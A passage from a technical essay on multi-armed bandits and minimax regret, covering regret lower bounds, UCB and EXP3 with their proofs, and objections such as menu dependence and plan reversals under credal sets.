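The same calculation works for any gap between the arms. Let B pay with probability $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ in the first environment and $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ in the second. Each pull of B now adds about $8\varepsilon^2$ to the divergence, and the regrets in the two environments are

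$$R_1=\varepsilon n,\qquad R_2\ \ge\ \varepsilon\left(T-n-2\varepsilon T\sqrt n\right)$$

The agent can easily detect a large gap, and missing a tiny one adds little regret, so nature does better to choose a gap in between. One such choice is $\varepsilon=1/(2\sqrt T)$, which turns the second expression into $\varepsilon(T-n-\sqrt{nT})$. If the agent tries B more than $T/4$ times, its regret in the first environment exceeds $\varepsilon T/4$. If it tries B fewer times than that, its regret in the second environment exceeds $\varepsilon T/4$. Its largest regret is therefore at least about $\varepsilon T/4$, or $\sqrt T/8$. For 10,000 rounds this is 12.5, which nature achieves with probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505.

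### The bound for K arms

More arms make the problem harder because the agent has to divide its trials among them. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that with $K$ arms and at least $K$ rounds, every policy has an expected regret of at least $\sqrt{KT}/20$ in some environment. In their proof, nature picks one arm at random and makes it pay with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$, while all the others pay with probability $\tfrac12$. Averaged over nature's pick, the regret of any policy is at least

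$$\varepsilon\left(T-\frac TK-\frac T2\sqrt{-\frac TK\ln(1-4\varepsilon^2)}\right)$$

The $T/K$ term is the number of times an agent would pull the good arm by luck, and the last term limits how many more times it can pull that arm by learning from the rewards. When $\varepsilon$ is small, $-\ln(1-4\varepsilon^2)$ is close to $4\varepsilon^2$, so setting $\varepsilon=\tfrac14\sqrt{K/T}$ makes the last term about $T/4$. The regret is then about $\tfrac14\sqrt{KT}\,(\tfrac34-\tfrac1K)$, which is $\sqrt{KT}/16$ for two arms and a larger multiple of $\sqrt{KT}$ for more arms. Accounting for the approximation lowers the constant to 1/20. Since this regret is an average over $K$ environments, at least one of them must produce at least that much.

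The square root comes from sampling error. When $T$ pulls are shared among $K$ arms, some arm gets at most $T/K$ of them, which is enough to detect only differences larger than about $\sqrt{K/T}$. Missing a difference of that size for $T$ rounds gives a regret of $T\sqrt{K/T} = \sqrt{KT}$.

Regret can grow much more slowly if the arms stay the same as the horizon gets longer. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) presents a 1985 theorem by Lai and Robbins about policies whose pulls of any worse arm grow more slowly than any power of $T$ on every bandit. In the long run, such a policy must pull a worse arm at least about $\ln T/d$ times, where $d$ is the divergence between that arm and the best one. It therefore never stops trying the worse arm, but it does so less and less often. If the two arms pay with probabilities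 0.4 and 0.5, the formula gives about 457 pulls of the worse arm in 10,000 rounds and about 114 more each time the horizon grows tenfold.

The proof again compares two bandits. In the second, the first bandit's worse arm is slightly better than the other, and an agent that tried it too rarely would not notice. The theorem does not contradict the $\sqrt{KT}$ bound. As Auer and colleagues point out, Lai and Robbins fix the arms and then let $T$ grow, whereas the $\sqrt{KT}$ bound allows the arms to depend on $T$. Minimax regret concerns the second case because it is defined by the worst environment at a given horizon.

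### Exploring through optimism

A simple method comes close to the lower bound. UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", pulls every arm once and then always picks the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives a version for rewards between −1 and 1, in which the estimate for an arm with average reward $\hat\mu_i$ after $n_i$ pulls is

$$\hat\mu_i+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{n_i}}$$

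The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. With a horizon of 10,000, it is 0.61 after 100 pulls of an arm and 0.12 after 2,500. An arm the agent has rarely pulled therefore keeps a large bonus, and the agent returns to it until the evidence rules it out. If the optimistic estimate is correct, the agent has found a good arm. If it is too high, the agent learns this from low rewards, and the bonus shrinks. A maximin agent instead judges an uncertain arm by the worst it could be.

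This version of UCB has regret of at most $8\sqrt{KT\ln T}+3K$ in any environment where each arm's average is fixed. The lower bound is $\sqrt{KT}/10$ on the same scale, which is twice as wide as one running from 0 to 1. Apart from constants, the bounds differ by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln T}$. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a modified version, MOSS, that removes this factor, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$.

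### Why feedback matters

An agent has to explore to keep its regret low only if it cannot see what rewards the other arms would have given. An investor, for example, can look up the price of a stock without owning it. In the earlier example, one arm gives 0.5 every round and the unknown arm gives either 0.9 or 0.1. An agent that sees both rewards every round can stay on the known arm for one round and switch if the other gave 0.9. Its regret is at most 0.4, and it never has to pull an arm just to learn about it. If the rewards are noisy, the agent can choose whichever arm has the better record so far, and its choice doesn't affect how much it learns.

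Even with full feedback, however, a maximin agent would ignore the rewards it observed for the other arms, just as the maximin health authority ignores its trial data. The need to explore therefore comes from combining a criterion that counts missed opportunities with feedback that covers only the chosen arm.

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi also describe work by Mannor and Shamir on intermediate problems, in which pulling one arm also reveals the rewards of related arms. Up to logarithmic factors, the worst-case regret is of order $\sqrt{\alpha T}$, where $\alpha$ is the size of the largest group of arms that reveal nothing about one another. If a website has 100 advertisements in five families, and showing one reveals how its whole family would have done, then $\alpha$ is 5 and the site has to explore about as much as if it had five advertisements.

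In another variant, the agent may ask to see all the rewards, but only in $m$ of the $T$ rounds. Its smallest worst-case regret is then of order $T\sqrt{\ln K/m}$, so an agent with a quarter as many looks has about twice the regret. The agent can achieve this rate by tossing a biased coin each round to decide whether to look.

### How EXP3 works

UCB relies on each arm having a fixed average reward. Auer and colleagues wanted a method that worked without this assumption, for problems such as choosing a route through a communication network, where the delays on each route may follow no stable pattern. In their adversarial bandit setting, an environment is a table that lists a reward between 0 and 1 for every arm in every round. These rewards can follow any pattern, but they are fixed before play begins. The agent assigns no probabilities to the possible tables and sees only the entries it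 picks.

No deterministic policy can keep regret low in this setting. Nature can work out in advance which arm the agent will pull in each round and give that arm a reward of 0 and another arm a reward of 1, so the agent gets no reward. With two arms, one must have a reward of 1 in at least half of the rounds, so the regret is at least $T/2$. UCB has the same weakness because past rewards determine its choices. An agent that randomises avoids this problem because nature cannot predict its random draws.

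Auer and colleagues' answer was EXP3, which stands for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". Later textbooks use a slightly simpler form that works with losses, where an arm's loss is 1 minus its reward. The agent keeps a running total $\tilde L_i$ of estimated losses for each arm, starting at zero, and repeats three steps in every round:

1. Give each arm $i$ a probability $p_i$ proportional to $e^{-\eta\tilde L_i}$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number called the learning rate.
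2. Draw an arm from these probabilities, pull it and observe its loss.
3. Divide the observed loss by the probability of the arm drawn, and add the result to that arm's total. Leave the other totals unchanged.

The estimated loss of arm $i$ in a round where its true loss is $\ell_i$ is therefore

$$\tilde\ell_i=\begin{cases}\ell_i/p_i & \text{if the agent pulls arm } i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

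The division corrects for how seldom the agent sees some arms. Suppose an arm has probability 0.1 and a loss of 0.6. One time in ten the agent pulls it and records a loss of 6, and nine times in ten it records 0, so the average record is 0.6. The same holds for every arm, because

$$p_i\cdot\frac{\ell_i}{p_i}+(1-p_i)\cdot0=\ell_i$$

An estimate is unbiased if its average equals the true value. The agent sees only one loss per round but still has an unbiased estimate of each of the $K$ losses. These estimates are noisy, because the estimate for a rarely pulled arm is usually zero and occasionally very large.

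EXP3 explores and exploits in the same steps. It always gives every arm a positive probability, and whenever the agent suffers a loss, it lowers the probability of the arm pulled and raises the others. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) presents EXP3 as an improvement on a simpler algorithm that explores and exploits in separate steps.

With two arms and 10,000 rounds, the learning rate that gives the best bound is $\sqrt{2\ln K/(KT)}$, or about 0.0083. Both arms start with probability 0.5. If the agent pulls the first arm and suffers a loss of 1, it records an estimated loss of 2, and that arm's weight falls by about 1.7 per cent. Its probability in the next round is 0.496. One loss changes the probability only slightly, but differences between the arms' losses accumulate over many rounds.

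Suppose the first arm loses 0.5 per round on average and the second loses 0.4. If the estimates stay close to their averages, the totals differ by 100 after 1,000 rounds, and the probability of pulling the worse arm has fallen to 0.30. After 5,000 rounds it is 0.015. The agent pulls the worse arm about 830 times in all, which adds about 83 to its total loss.

### The proof of the regret bound

EXP3's expected regret is at most $\sqrt{2TK\ln K}$ for every table of rewards, which is about 167 in the example with two arms and 10,000 rounds. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) outlines the structure of the proof, which first bounds the regret on the estimated losses, then extends the bound to the true losses because the estimates are unbiased.

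Let $W_t$ be the sum of the weights $e^{-\eta\tilde L_i}$ after round $t$. All the weights start at 1, so $W_0=K$. In each round, every weight shrinks by a factor of $e^{-\eta\tilde\ell_i}$. Since $p_i$ is arm $i$'s share of the total weight, and $e^{-x}\le1-x+x^2/2$ when $x$ is not negative,

$$\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}}=\sum_i p_i e^{-\eta\tilde\ell_i}\ \le\ 1-\eta\sum_i p_i\tilde\ell_i+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_i p_i\tilde\ell_i^{\,2}$$

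The next step is to take logarithms, using $\ln(1+x)\le x$, and add up all the rounds. This shows that the total weight must fall a long way if the agent suffers heavy losses. But the total weight can never be smaller than the weight of any single arm $k$, which is $e^{-\eta\tilde L_k}$ at the end. Putting the two facts together gives

$$\sum_t\sum_i p_i\tilde\ell_i-\tilde L_k\ \le\ \frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac\eta2\sum_t\sum_i p_i\tilde\ell_i^{\,2}$$

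In expectation, the left-hand side is the agent's total loss minus the loss from always pulling arm $k$, which is the regret when $k$ is the best arm. The sum $\sum_i p_i\tilde\ell_i$ is the loss the agent suffered in each round, because multiplying by $p_i$ cancels the division by $p_i$ in the estimate. The expected value of $\tilde L_k$ is the true total loss of arm $k$.

On the right-hand side, $\sum_i p_i\tilde\ell_i^{\,2}$ is at most 1 divided by the probability of the arm pulled. The agent pulls arm $i$ with probability $p_i$, so the average of this quantity is $\sum_i p_i\cdot(1/p_i)=K$. The expected regret is therefore at most

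$$\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta KT}{2}$$

A small learning rate makes the first term large because the agent is slow to abandon bad arms, while a large one makes the second term large because the agent reacts too strongly to noisy estimates. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, at $\eta=\sqrt{2\ln K/(KT)}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2TK\ln K}$. In the example, each term is about 83 at this rate.

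The proof also shows how much limited feedback weakens the bound. If the agent saw every loss, it could use the true losses instead of the estimates, and $\sum_i p_i\ell_i^2$ would be at most 1 instead of averaging up to $K$. The bound would then be $\sqrt{2T\ln K}$. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) attributes the extra factor of $\sqrt K$ to seeing one entry instead of the full column. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 118 with full feedback and 167 without. With 100 arms, it is about 303 with full feedback and 3,035 without.

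The agent does not need to know the horizon in advance. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that if the learning rate falls over time as $\sqrt{\ln K/(tK)}$, the regret is at most $2\sqrt{TK\ln K}$, or about 235 in the example. EXP3's upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a constant times $\sqrt{\ln K}$. Audibert and Bubeck removed the logarithm in 2009 by replacing the exponential weights with a different function of the estimated losses.

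### Whether to add uniform exploration

The original EXP3 included an extra step in which the agent, with a small probability $\gamma$, ignored the weights and picked an arm uniformly at random. Auer and colleagues added this so that the agent would keep trying every arm, in case one that did badly at first improved later. In the example, their formula sets $\gamma$ to about 0.009, or about 90 purely random pulls in 10,000 rounds. Their regret bound was $2.63\sqrt{TK\ln K}$, or about 310.

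The uniform exploration step is not needed to keep expected regret low. Gilles Stoltz observed this in 2005, and the proof above does not use the step. *Online Learning* (2019) first analyses the algorithm with uniform exploration, then shows through a tighter analysis that it is unnecessary. The random draws in the second step of EXP3 already provide all the exploration the bound requires.

Expected regret is an average over the agent's own random draws, though, and the regret in a single run can be much larger. Auer and colleagues calculated that, even with the extra step, the variance of EXP3's total reward can be of order $T^{3/2}$, so its regret may reach order $T^{3/4}$, or about 1,000 for 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants. Because this variance comes from dividing by small probabilities, they proposed EXP3.P, which combines uniform exploration with a bonus for rarely pulled arms and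 has low regret with high probability.

Neu (2015) proved in *Explore no more* that guarantees of this kind don't require uniform exploration, which many researchers then thought essential. His algorithm, EXP3-IX, adds a small number $\gamma$ to the arm's probability before dividing the loss by it, so the estimate becomes $\ell_i/(p_i+\gamma)$. In the example, $\gamma$ is about 0.004. If an arm has probability 0.01 and a loss of 1, the agent records a loss of about 71 instead of 100 when it pulls the arm. The average estimate is then about 0.71, so the arm looks better than it is, and the agent tries it a little more often than under plain EXP3.

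This slight optimism works better than forced exploration when many arms are bad. Neu explains that an agent required to sample uniformly keeps incurring losses from bad arms long after it has identified the good ones. The main constant in the high-probability bound also fell, from 5.15 to about 2.83. A designer's choice depends on whether low average regret is enough or regret must also be low in a single run. Neither goal requires a separate rule for exploration.

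### The best fixed arm as comparator

EXP3's guarantee uses a weaker comparator than Savage's. Under Savage's definition, the comparator is the best policy for someone who knows the environment. In an adversarial bandit the environment is the whole table, so that person would pick the best arm in every single round. EXP3's comparator also benefits from knowing the table but must choose one arm and keep it for all $T$ rounds:

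$$R_T=\max_i\sum_{t=1}^T x_i(t)-\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^T x_{I_t}(t)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is the reward of arm $i$ in round $t$, and $I_t$ is the arm the agent pulls. Auer and colleagues call this "weak regret".

No agent can keep regret against the stronger comparator sublinear. Suppose that in each of 10,000 rounds a fair coin toss decides which of two arms pays 1, and the other pays 0. Any agent earns 5,000 on average, because past tosses don't help it predict the next one. Someone who knew the table would earn 10,000. The average regret is therefore 5,000, and it stays at half the horizon however long the agent plays, even with full feedback. Every policy does equally badly on these tables, so this form of regret gives the agent little reason to prefer one policy to another.

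In the same example, the best fixed arm earns only about 5,040 on average. This is slightly more than 5,000 because one arm usually gets a few more of the tosses, and the best arm is chosen in hindsight. The agent's regret is then about 40. No policy for two arms and 10,000 rounds can therefore have a worst-case regret below about 40, so EXP3's 167 is within about a factor of four of the best possible.

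In an ordinary bandit, where every arm has a fixed average reward, the two comparators coincide if the comparator knows only the odds, as in Savage's second version of regret. Someone who knows the averages but cannot foresee individual rewards does best by always pulling the arm with the highest average. The fixed-arm comparator is therefore natural when the arms are stable, but it may set too low a standard when they change. Suppose that over 10,000 rounds one arm pays 1 in each of the first 5,000 and 0 afterwards, while the other does the reverse. The best fixed arm earns 5,000, so EXP3's bound guarantees only 4,833, although an agent that switched once at the right time would earn 10,000.

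Auer and colleagues therefore also considered comparators that may switch arms. Their EXP3.S never lets an arm's weight fall too far, so an arm that has done badly can recover quickly. Against any sequence made up of at most $S$ stretches on a single arm, its regret is at most

$$2\sqrt{e-1}\,\sqrt{KT\,(S\ln(KT)+e)}$$

With $S=2$, the bound in the example is about 1,760, so the agent earns at least 8,240 on average. The guarantee weakens as the comparator is allowed more stretches. With more than about 73, the bound exceeds 10,000 and guarantees nothing.

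A comparator can also respond to information. If every round comes with a label, such as a patient's neighbourhood, the agent can run a separate copy of EXP3 for each label. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that with $S$ labels the agent's regret is at most $\sqrt{2TSK\ln K}$, measured against the best fixed choice for each label. For example, a doctor might choose between two treatments for each of 10,000 patients from ten neighbourhoods, seeing only whether the chosen treatment worked. The doctor would successfully treat at most about 527 fewer patients than someone who knew the best treatment for each neighbourhood from the start.

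More generally, the agent can compete with the best of $N$ strategies of any kind, such as the recommendations of $N$ advisers. A version called EXP4 keeps weights on the strategies instead of the arms, and its regret is of order $\sqrt{TK\ln N}$. Because $N$ appears only inside a logarithm, the list of strategies can be very long. The designer still has to choose the list, and the regret bound does not cover strategies left off it.

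### Low regret and the value of a game

An agent with low regret also secures the maximin value of a repeated zero-sum game on average, even if it does not know the payoffs. Let $v$ be the value of one round, which is the highest average payoff that a mixture of actions can guarantee, and let $p$ be a mixture that guarantees it. Whatever the opponent does, someone who used $p$ in every round would earn at least $vT$ in expectation. That total is a weighted average of what the individual actions would have earned, so the best single action would have earned at least as much. If the agent's regret against the best action is at most $R$, then

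$$\text{agent's expected total}\ \ge\ \max_i\sum_t x_i(t)-R\ \ge\ \sum_i p_i\sum_t x_i(t)-R\ \ge\ vT-R$$

Dividing by $T$ shows that the average payoff is at least $v-R/T$, which approaches $v$ if regret is sublinear. Auer and colleagues proved this for a version of EXP3 that needs to know only the number of actions and the range of possible payoffs, not the horizon. The result holds even if the opponent sees the agent's past moves, as long as each round's payoffs depend only on that round's moves.

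The best mixture in Sniedovich's table guarantees 2.5. The payoffs run from 1 to 4, so EXP3's regret over 10,000 rounds is at most three times 167, or about 500, and its average payoff is at least 2.45 whichever states occur. If the first state occurs every time, the second option always pays 4, and EXP3 averages at least 3.95. An agent that uses the maximin mixture in every round gets 2.5 in either case.

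EXP3 secures the maximin value only as a long-run average, though. If a safe arm gives a reward of 0.5 in every round, an agent that always chooses it is certain to earn 5,000 over 10,000 rounds, whereas EXP3's bound guarantees an expected 4,833. The possible shortfall grows to about 1,665 after a million rounds, but falls from 0.017 to 0.0017 per round. A maximin agent that counts its total reward would not accept even this shortfall. For an agent that cares about its long-run average, the loss from exploring disappears, as long as no single trial can do lasting damage. Kosoy goes further and measures regret directly against the value of the game.

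The same connection allows a computer to find maximin policies by keeping regret low. In *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret*, Androulakis and Dimitrakakis (2014) have a program play repeatedly against a simulated nature. In each round the program holds a mixture of policies, nature picks the distribution over environments that is worst for that mixture, and the program gives more weight to the policies that would have done well. The program can calculate what every policy would have earned, so it has full feedback and does not need to explore.

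With $N$ policies and rewards between −1 and 1, the regret after $M$ rounds is at most $2\sqrt{M\ln N}$, plus any error in estimating the rewards. With 1,000 policies and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.05 per round, ignoring estimation error, so the average of the program's mixtures guarantees a value within about 0.05 of the maximin value. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis also considered giving the program bandit feedback, so that it would not have to evaluate every policy in every round, but the bound they obtained grows in proportion to the number of policies, which makes it impractical. They thought the full-feedback method was feasible for small problems but knew of no useful procedure for larger ones.

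## Objections to minimax regret: irrelevant options and broken plans

Minimax regret measures each policy against the best one available. This leads an agent to explore, but it also means the agent's choice between two options can depend on a third that it doesn't take. Suppose an agent has to pick A or B without knowing which of two states holds, and someone then offers it C as well.

| Option | Reward, state 1 | Reward, state 2 | Lowest reward | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
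|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 1 | – | 7 |

Without C, an agent using minimax regret picks A. Adding C raises the best reward in state 2 from 4 to 9, so A can now fall 9 short of the best reward and the agent switches to B, even though the rewards for A and B haven't changed. An agent using maximin picks B with or without C, because an option's lowest reward doesn't depend on the other options.

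The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret on these grounds in 1954. According to lecture slides from cemmap, a London research centre for econometrics, he complained that the rule sometimes violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Part of his condition, according to *Decision-Making Under Ignorance*, is that if new options displace the old winner, at least one of the new options must be among the winners. Minimax regret violates this condition here because adding C displaces A but makes B the winner.

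Randomising doesn't solve the problem. With only A and B, the agent does best to pick B with probability 0.4. If the third option pays −12 in state 1 and 9 in state 2, the agent does best to pick B with probability 0.9, even though it never picks the third option.

### When an extra option stops the trials

An added option can also change whether the agent gathers information. Halpern and Leung, in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, describe a robot that has fallen downstairs with 1,000 cupcakes and broken either one or ten. The client will accept one broken cupcake but not ten. If the robot carries on, it gains 10,000 if one is broken and loses 10,000 if ten are. Going back for new cupcakes earns nothing. Checking the box first reduces the payoff by 4,999 but lets the robot choose the better of the other two actions.

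Checking has a largest regret of 4,999, against 10,000 for each of the other two options, so the robot checks. Now add a gamble that wins 20,000 in one of the two cases and loses 20,000 in the other. The robot won't take the gamble, because its largest regret is 20,000. But adding it raises the largest regret of checking to 14,999, while the largest regret of carrying on stays at 10,000. A robot that can't randomise therefore carries on without looking in the box.

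In a bandit, an extra arm can stop exploration almost completely. The earlier agent had 100 rounds, a known arm with a reward of 0.5, and an unknown arm whose reward was either always 0.9 or always 0.1. Under minimax regret, the agent tried the unknown arm. Suppose a third arm gives a reward of 1 every round in one environment, where the unknown arm is bad, and −1,000,000 per pull in all the others.

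| Policy | Regret, unknown arm bad | Regret, unknown arm good | Regret, third arm good | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never try either | 0 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Try the unknown arm once | 0.4 | 0 | 50.4 | 50.4 |

The third arm is too dangerous to try, but the agent's largest regret now comes from the environment where that arm is good, and testing the unknown arm there adds 0.4 to that regret. So the agent stays on the known arm, giving up a possible gain of 40 to avoid adding 0.4, just as the maximin agent did. If it may randomise, its chance of trying anything new drops from about 99% to less than 0.01%. A longer horizon doesn't help until it reaches about two million rounds, when the third arm becomes worth the risk.

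One reply is that regret is meant to depend on what was achievable. Someone who gets 0 when 9 was on offer has done worse than someone who gets 0 when the most on offer was 4. The dependence also has limits, since one of the axioms Halpern and Leung list is that an added option can make a difference only if, in some state, it does better than every existing option.

The reply seems fair as an account of how badly the agent has done, but weaker as a reason to switch from A to B, because B yields 4 more than A in state 2 whether or not C exists. In the bandit, a designer can avoid the problem by leaving the third arm out of the comparator, much as EXP3's comparator leaves out policies that switch arms. The agent then tries the unknown arm again, but its behaviour depends on what the designer counts as achievable.

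Adding an option can't reorder the others for an agent that minimizes expected regret under a single probability distribution. Its expected regret is the expected best reward minus its own expected reward, and the expected best reward is the same whichever option it chooses. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, therefore treats violations of the independence of irrelevant alternatives as the behavioural sign that an agent perceives ambiguity.

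### What each rule gives up

*Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compares rules for choosing without probabilities by the axioms they satisfy. Three conditions from this literature distinguish maximin, minimax regret and the rule that treats all states as equally likely.

| Condition | Maximin | Minimax regret | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an option doesn't reorder the others | Yes | No | Yes |
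| A bonus that the agent can't influence doesn't change its choice | No | Yes | Yes |
| Splitting a state into two identical ones doesn't change the choice | Yes | Yes | No |

The bonus of 7 in the opening example showed that maximin fails the second condition, which TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) call bonus invariance. Giving every state the same probability doesn't solve the problem, because it violates the third condition. An agent that does this picks A over B, because A averages 4 and B averages 3. If someone describes state 2 as two states with the same rewards, A averages 2.67 and B averages 3.33, so the agent switches to B.

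Independence is the condition that matters for agents with credal sets. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent gets what it chose or a fixed ticket. The ticket is the same whatever the agent chose, so it seems irrelevant to the choice. The safe option is worth 4 in both states, and the risky one is worth 3 in the bad state and 10 in the good one. If the ticket pays 7 in the bad state and nothing in the good one, the safe option now averages 5.5 in the bad state and 2 in the good one, while the risky option averages 5 in both. A maximin agent therefore switches from safe to risky because of the ticket. A minimax regret agent makes the same choice as before, because the coin toss halves every regret.

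Halpern and Leung report the axioms that characterise each rule. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler characterised maxmin expected utility using a weaker form of independence that covers only tickets with the same value in every state. Takashi Hayashi and Stoye gave axioms for the regret rule, which keeps full independence as long as the ticket is mixed into every option on the menu. However, the regret rule's ranking of two options can depend on the rest of the menu.

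Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, listed eight properties that a criterion should have and noted that no common criterion has them all. An iterated form of minimax regret does, but only for decision problems that meet certain conditions, and Nordbrock gave examples showing that these conditions are needed. The designer of a learner may find menu dependence the easier fault to accept, since they can choose the comparator but usually can't choose the rewards the environment gives regardless of the agent's actions.

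### Options that expire

Menu dependence can also make an agent abandon its plans. Suppose the agent must either book C today or choose between A and B tomorrow, and it learns nothing overnight. Today, its best plan under minimax regret is to pass up C and take B tomorrow. Tomorrow only A and B are left, and if the agent calculates regret from those two alone, it takes A. Yet A was the worst of the three options when the agent made its plan, with a maximum regret of 9.

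An agent that foresees this knows it will never take B. Its choice is between A and C, so it books C. Economists call this agent sophisticated. With the same rule and rewards, an agent that sticks to its plan gets B, one that recomputes gets A, and one that predicts its own recomputing gets C.

Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, explain procrastination with the example of a student who has an exam in two days and plans to play today and study tomorrow. The next day, she can no longer study on both days, so she compares only studying and playing, and plays again. If she still counted the lost chance of an excellent mark, she would study. They prove that an agent that learns nothing new never reverses its plan if it still counts such lost opportunities when it computes regret.

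An agent that ignores options it no longer has can't always follow its best plan, though many decision theorists think it irrational to care about such options. Halpern and Leung describe two decision problems that become identical after the first step, although the plan that is best as judged at the start requires a different second step in each. An agent that considers only its remaining options must take the same second step in both problems, so it can't follow both plans.

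### Plans that break after an observation

Keeping the comparator fixed isn't enough if the agent learns something partway through a plan. Suppose a machine pays 10 or nothing, and the agent can either play it or take a sure 5. Before choosing, the agent sees a light, which is red or green with equal probability. The machine pays out with probability 0.9 under one colour and 0.3 under the other, but the agent doesn't know which colour is the good one.

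| Policy | Average reward if red is good | Average reward if green is good | Lowest average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Play only on red | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Play only on green | 4 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Never play | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The comparator here knows which colour is good but not whether the machine will pay, so it averages 7. Before the agent sees the light, the best plan under both rules is to play regardless of its colour.

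Suppose the light is red. If the agent updates each distribution separately and applies maximin again, it finds that the chance of winning might be only 0.3. Playing then guarantees an average of only 3, so the agent takes the 5. It does the same if the light is green. The agent therefore plans to play but never does, which lowers its guarantee from 6 to 5. The same problem led the doctor in the earlier example to pay not to learn a patient's address.

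Minimax regret has a milder version of the problem in this case. After red, playing has a regret of 2 if red is the bad colour, and declining has a regret of 4 if it is the good one. The agent therefore plays with probability 2/3. If it does this under both colours, its largest regret measured from the start is 4/3 instead of 1.

Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton proved in 1993 that, under a few assumptions, only an agent that updates like a Bayesian is safe from such reversals. Halpern and Leung point out that one of these assumptions fails for regret with a fixed comparator, so the theorem does not rule out exceptions in that case.

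The simplest remedy is to choose the whole policy in advance and keep to it, as with Savage's notebook. An agent that does this plays the machine whichever colour the light shows, keeps its guarantee of 6 and limits its regret to 1. But it has to act against what the same rule would recommend once the agent has seen the light, and it has to plan for every possible history before it starts.

### Weights that respond to evidence

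Separate updating causes another problem, which matters more to a learner. Suppose a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Halpern and Leung point out that after 100 flips, separate updating still leaves that whole range possible for the next flip. The flips are independent under each distribution in the set, so observing them doesn't change any distribution's probability of heads on the next flip. Separate updating also doesn't account for how poorly some of the distributions fit the earlier flips.

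Their remedy is to give each distribution $\mu$ a weight $\alpha_\mu$ between 0 and 1, with at least one weight equal to 1. The agent then chooses the policy that minimises its largest weighted expected regret:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_\mu\ \alpha_\mu\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\text{regret of }\pi]$$

After observing an event $E$, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability that the distribution gave to $E$, then rescales so that the largest weight is 1 again:

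$$\alpha_\mu\ \leftarrow\ \frac{\alpha_\mu\,\mu(E)}{\max_\nu \alpha_\nu\,\nu(E)}$$

Suppose a passer-by tells the cupcake robot that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. The probability of this was 0.9 if one cupcake was broken and about 0.35 if ten were, so the weight of the ten-broken hypothesis falls to about 0.39. Without the extra gamble, the largest weighted regret of carrying on is then about 3,900, which is below the 4,999 for checking, so the robot carries on. With separate updating, both hypotheses would keep their full weight, and the robot would still check even after hearing that 990 cupcakes were intact.

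This rule is ordinary minimax expected regret if every weight stays at 1, and it maximises expected reward if only one distribution keeps any weight. Halpern and Leung note that if the source of the observations is stable, the weights will almost surely concentrate on the distributions closest to the true one. They warn against using the method when the source changes, for example if someone tosses a different coin each time.

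The weights help an agent learn, but they don't stop it from breaking its plans. Red and green are equally likely whichever colour is good, so seeing the light leaves both weights at 1 and the agent changes its plan as before. Only the results of playing change the weights. Each win on red cuts the weight of the hypothesis that green is good to a third of its value, relative to the weight of the hypothesis that red is good. Halpern and Leung also give an example in which a student plans to study but then prefers to play, whether she learns that the exam is hard or easy, even with weights and a fixed comparator. An agent that uses weights may therefore still need to commit to its policy in advance.

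### Rectangularity

Changing the credal set can also prevent reversals. A set is rectangular if nature can choose the worst distribution at each stage and after each history without that choice limiting its choices elsewhere. The set in the machine example isn't rectangular, because if red is bad then green must be good. To make it rectangular, we have to add the possibilities that both colours are good and that both are bad.

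With this larger set, playing guarantees an average of only 3, so a maximin agent decides at the start to take the 5, and seeing the light never changes that decision. A minimax-regret agent decides at the start to play with probability 2/3 and would choose the same probability after seeing the light. Epstein and Martin Schneider proved in 2003 that rectangularity prevents reversals under maxmin expected utility. Hayashi proved a similar result for regret, and Halpern and Leung extended it to weighted sets, with a comparator that includes lost opportunities. Hayashi also showed that if the comparator excludes them, the agent can stay consistent only if it has a single distribution at every stage after the first.

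However, consistency lowers the maximin agent's guarantee in the machine example to 5, when it could have had 6 by committing to a policy under the original set. Halpern and Leung add that rectangularity often fails in practice.

A learner can lose much more from making the set rectangular. Suppose a known arm gives a reward of 0.5 every round, while one of two unknown arms gives 1 with probability 0.9 and the other gives 1 with probability 0.1. The agent could pull the first unknown arm three times, keep it if it gives a reward at least twice, and otherwise switch to the second. Over 100 rounds this guarantees an expected total of about 85. If the set is rectangular, either probability can apply on each pull, regardless of earlier pulls. Past results then don't help predict the next pull, and an unknown arm guarantees an expected reward of only 0.1 a round. A maximin agent no longer breaks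 its plans, but it has no reason to explore and stays on the known arm for a total of 50.

### Computing by stages

Rectangularity also makes maximin much easier to compute. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Alvarez and Ferrando, 2026) studies rules for choosing a patient's treatment at each visit based on the patient's state. The goal is to choose a rule from past records, but doctors may have based their decisions on a temporary symptom that nobody wrote down. The records therefore only narrow the probabilities of what happens after treatment $a$ in state $s$ at visit $t$ to a set $Q_t(s,a)$.

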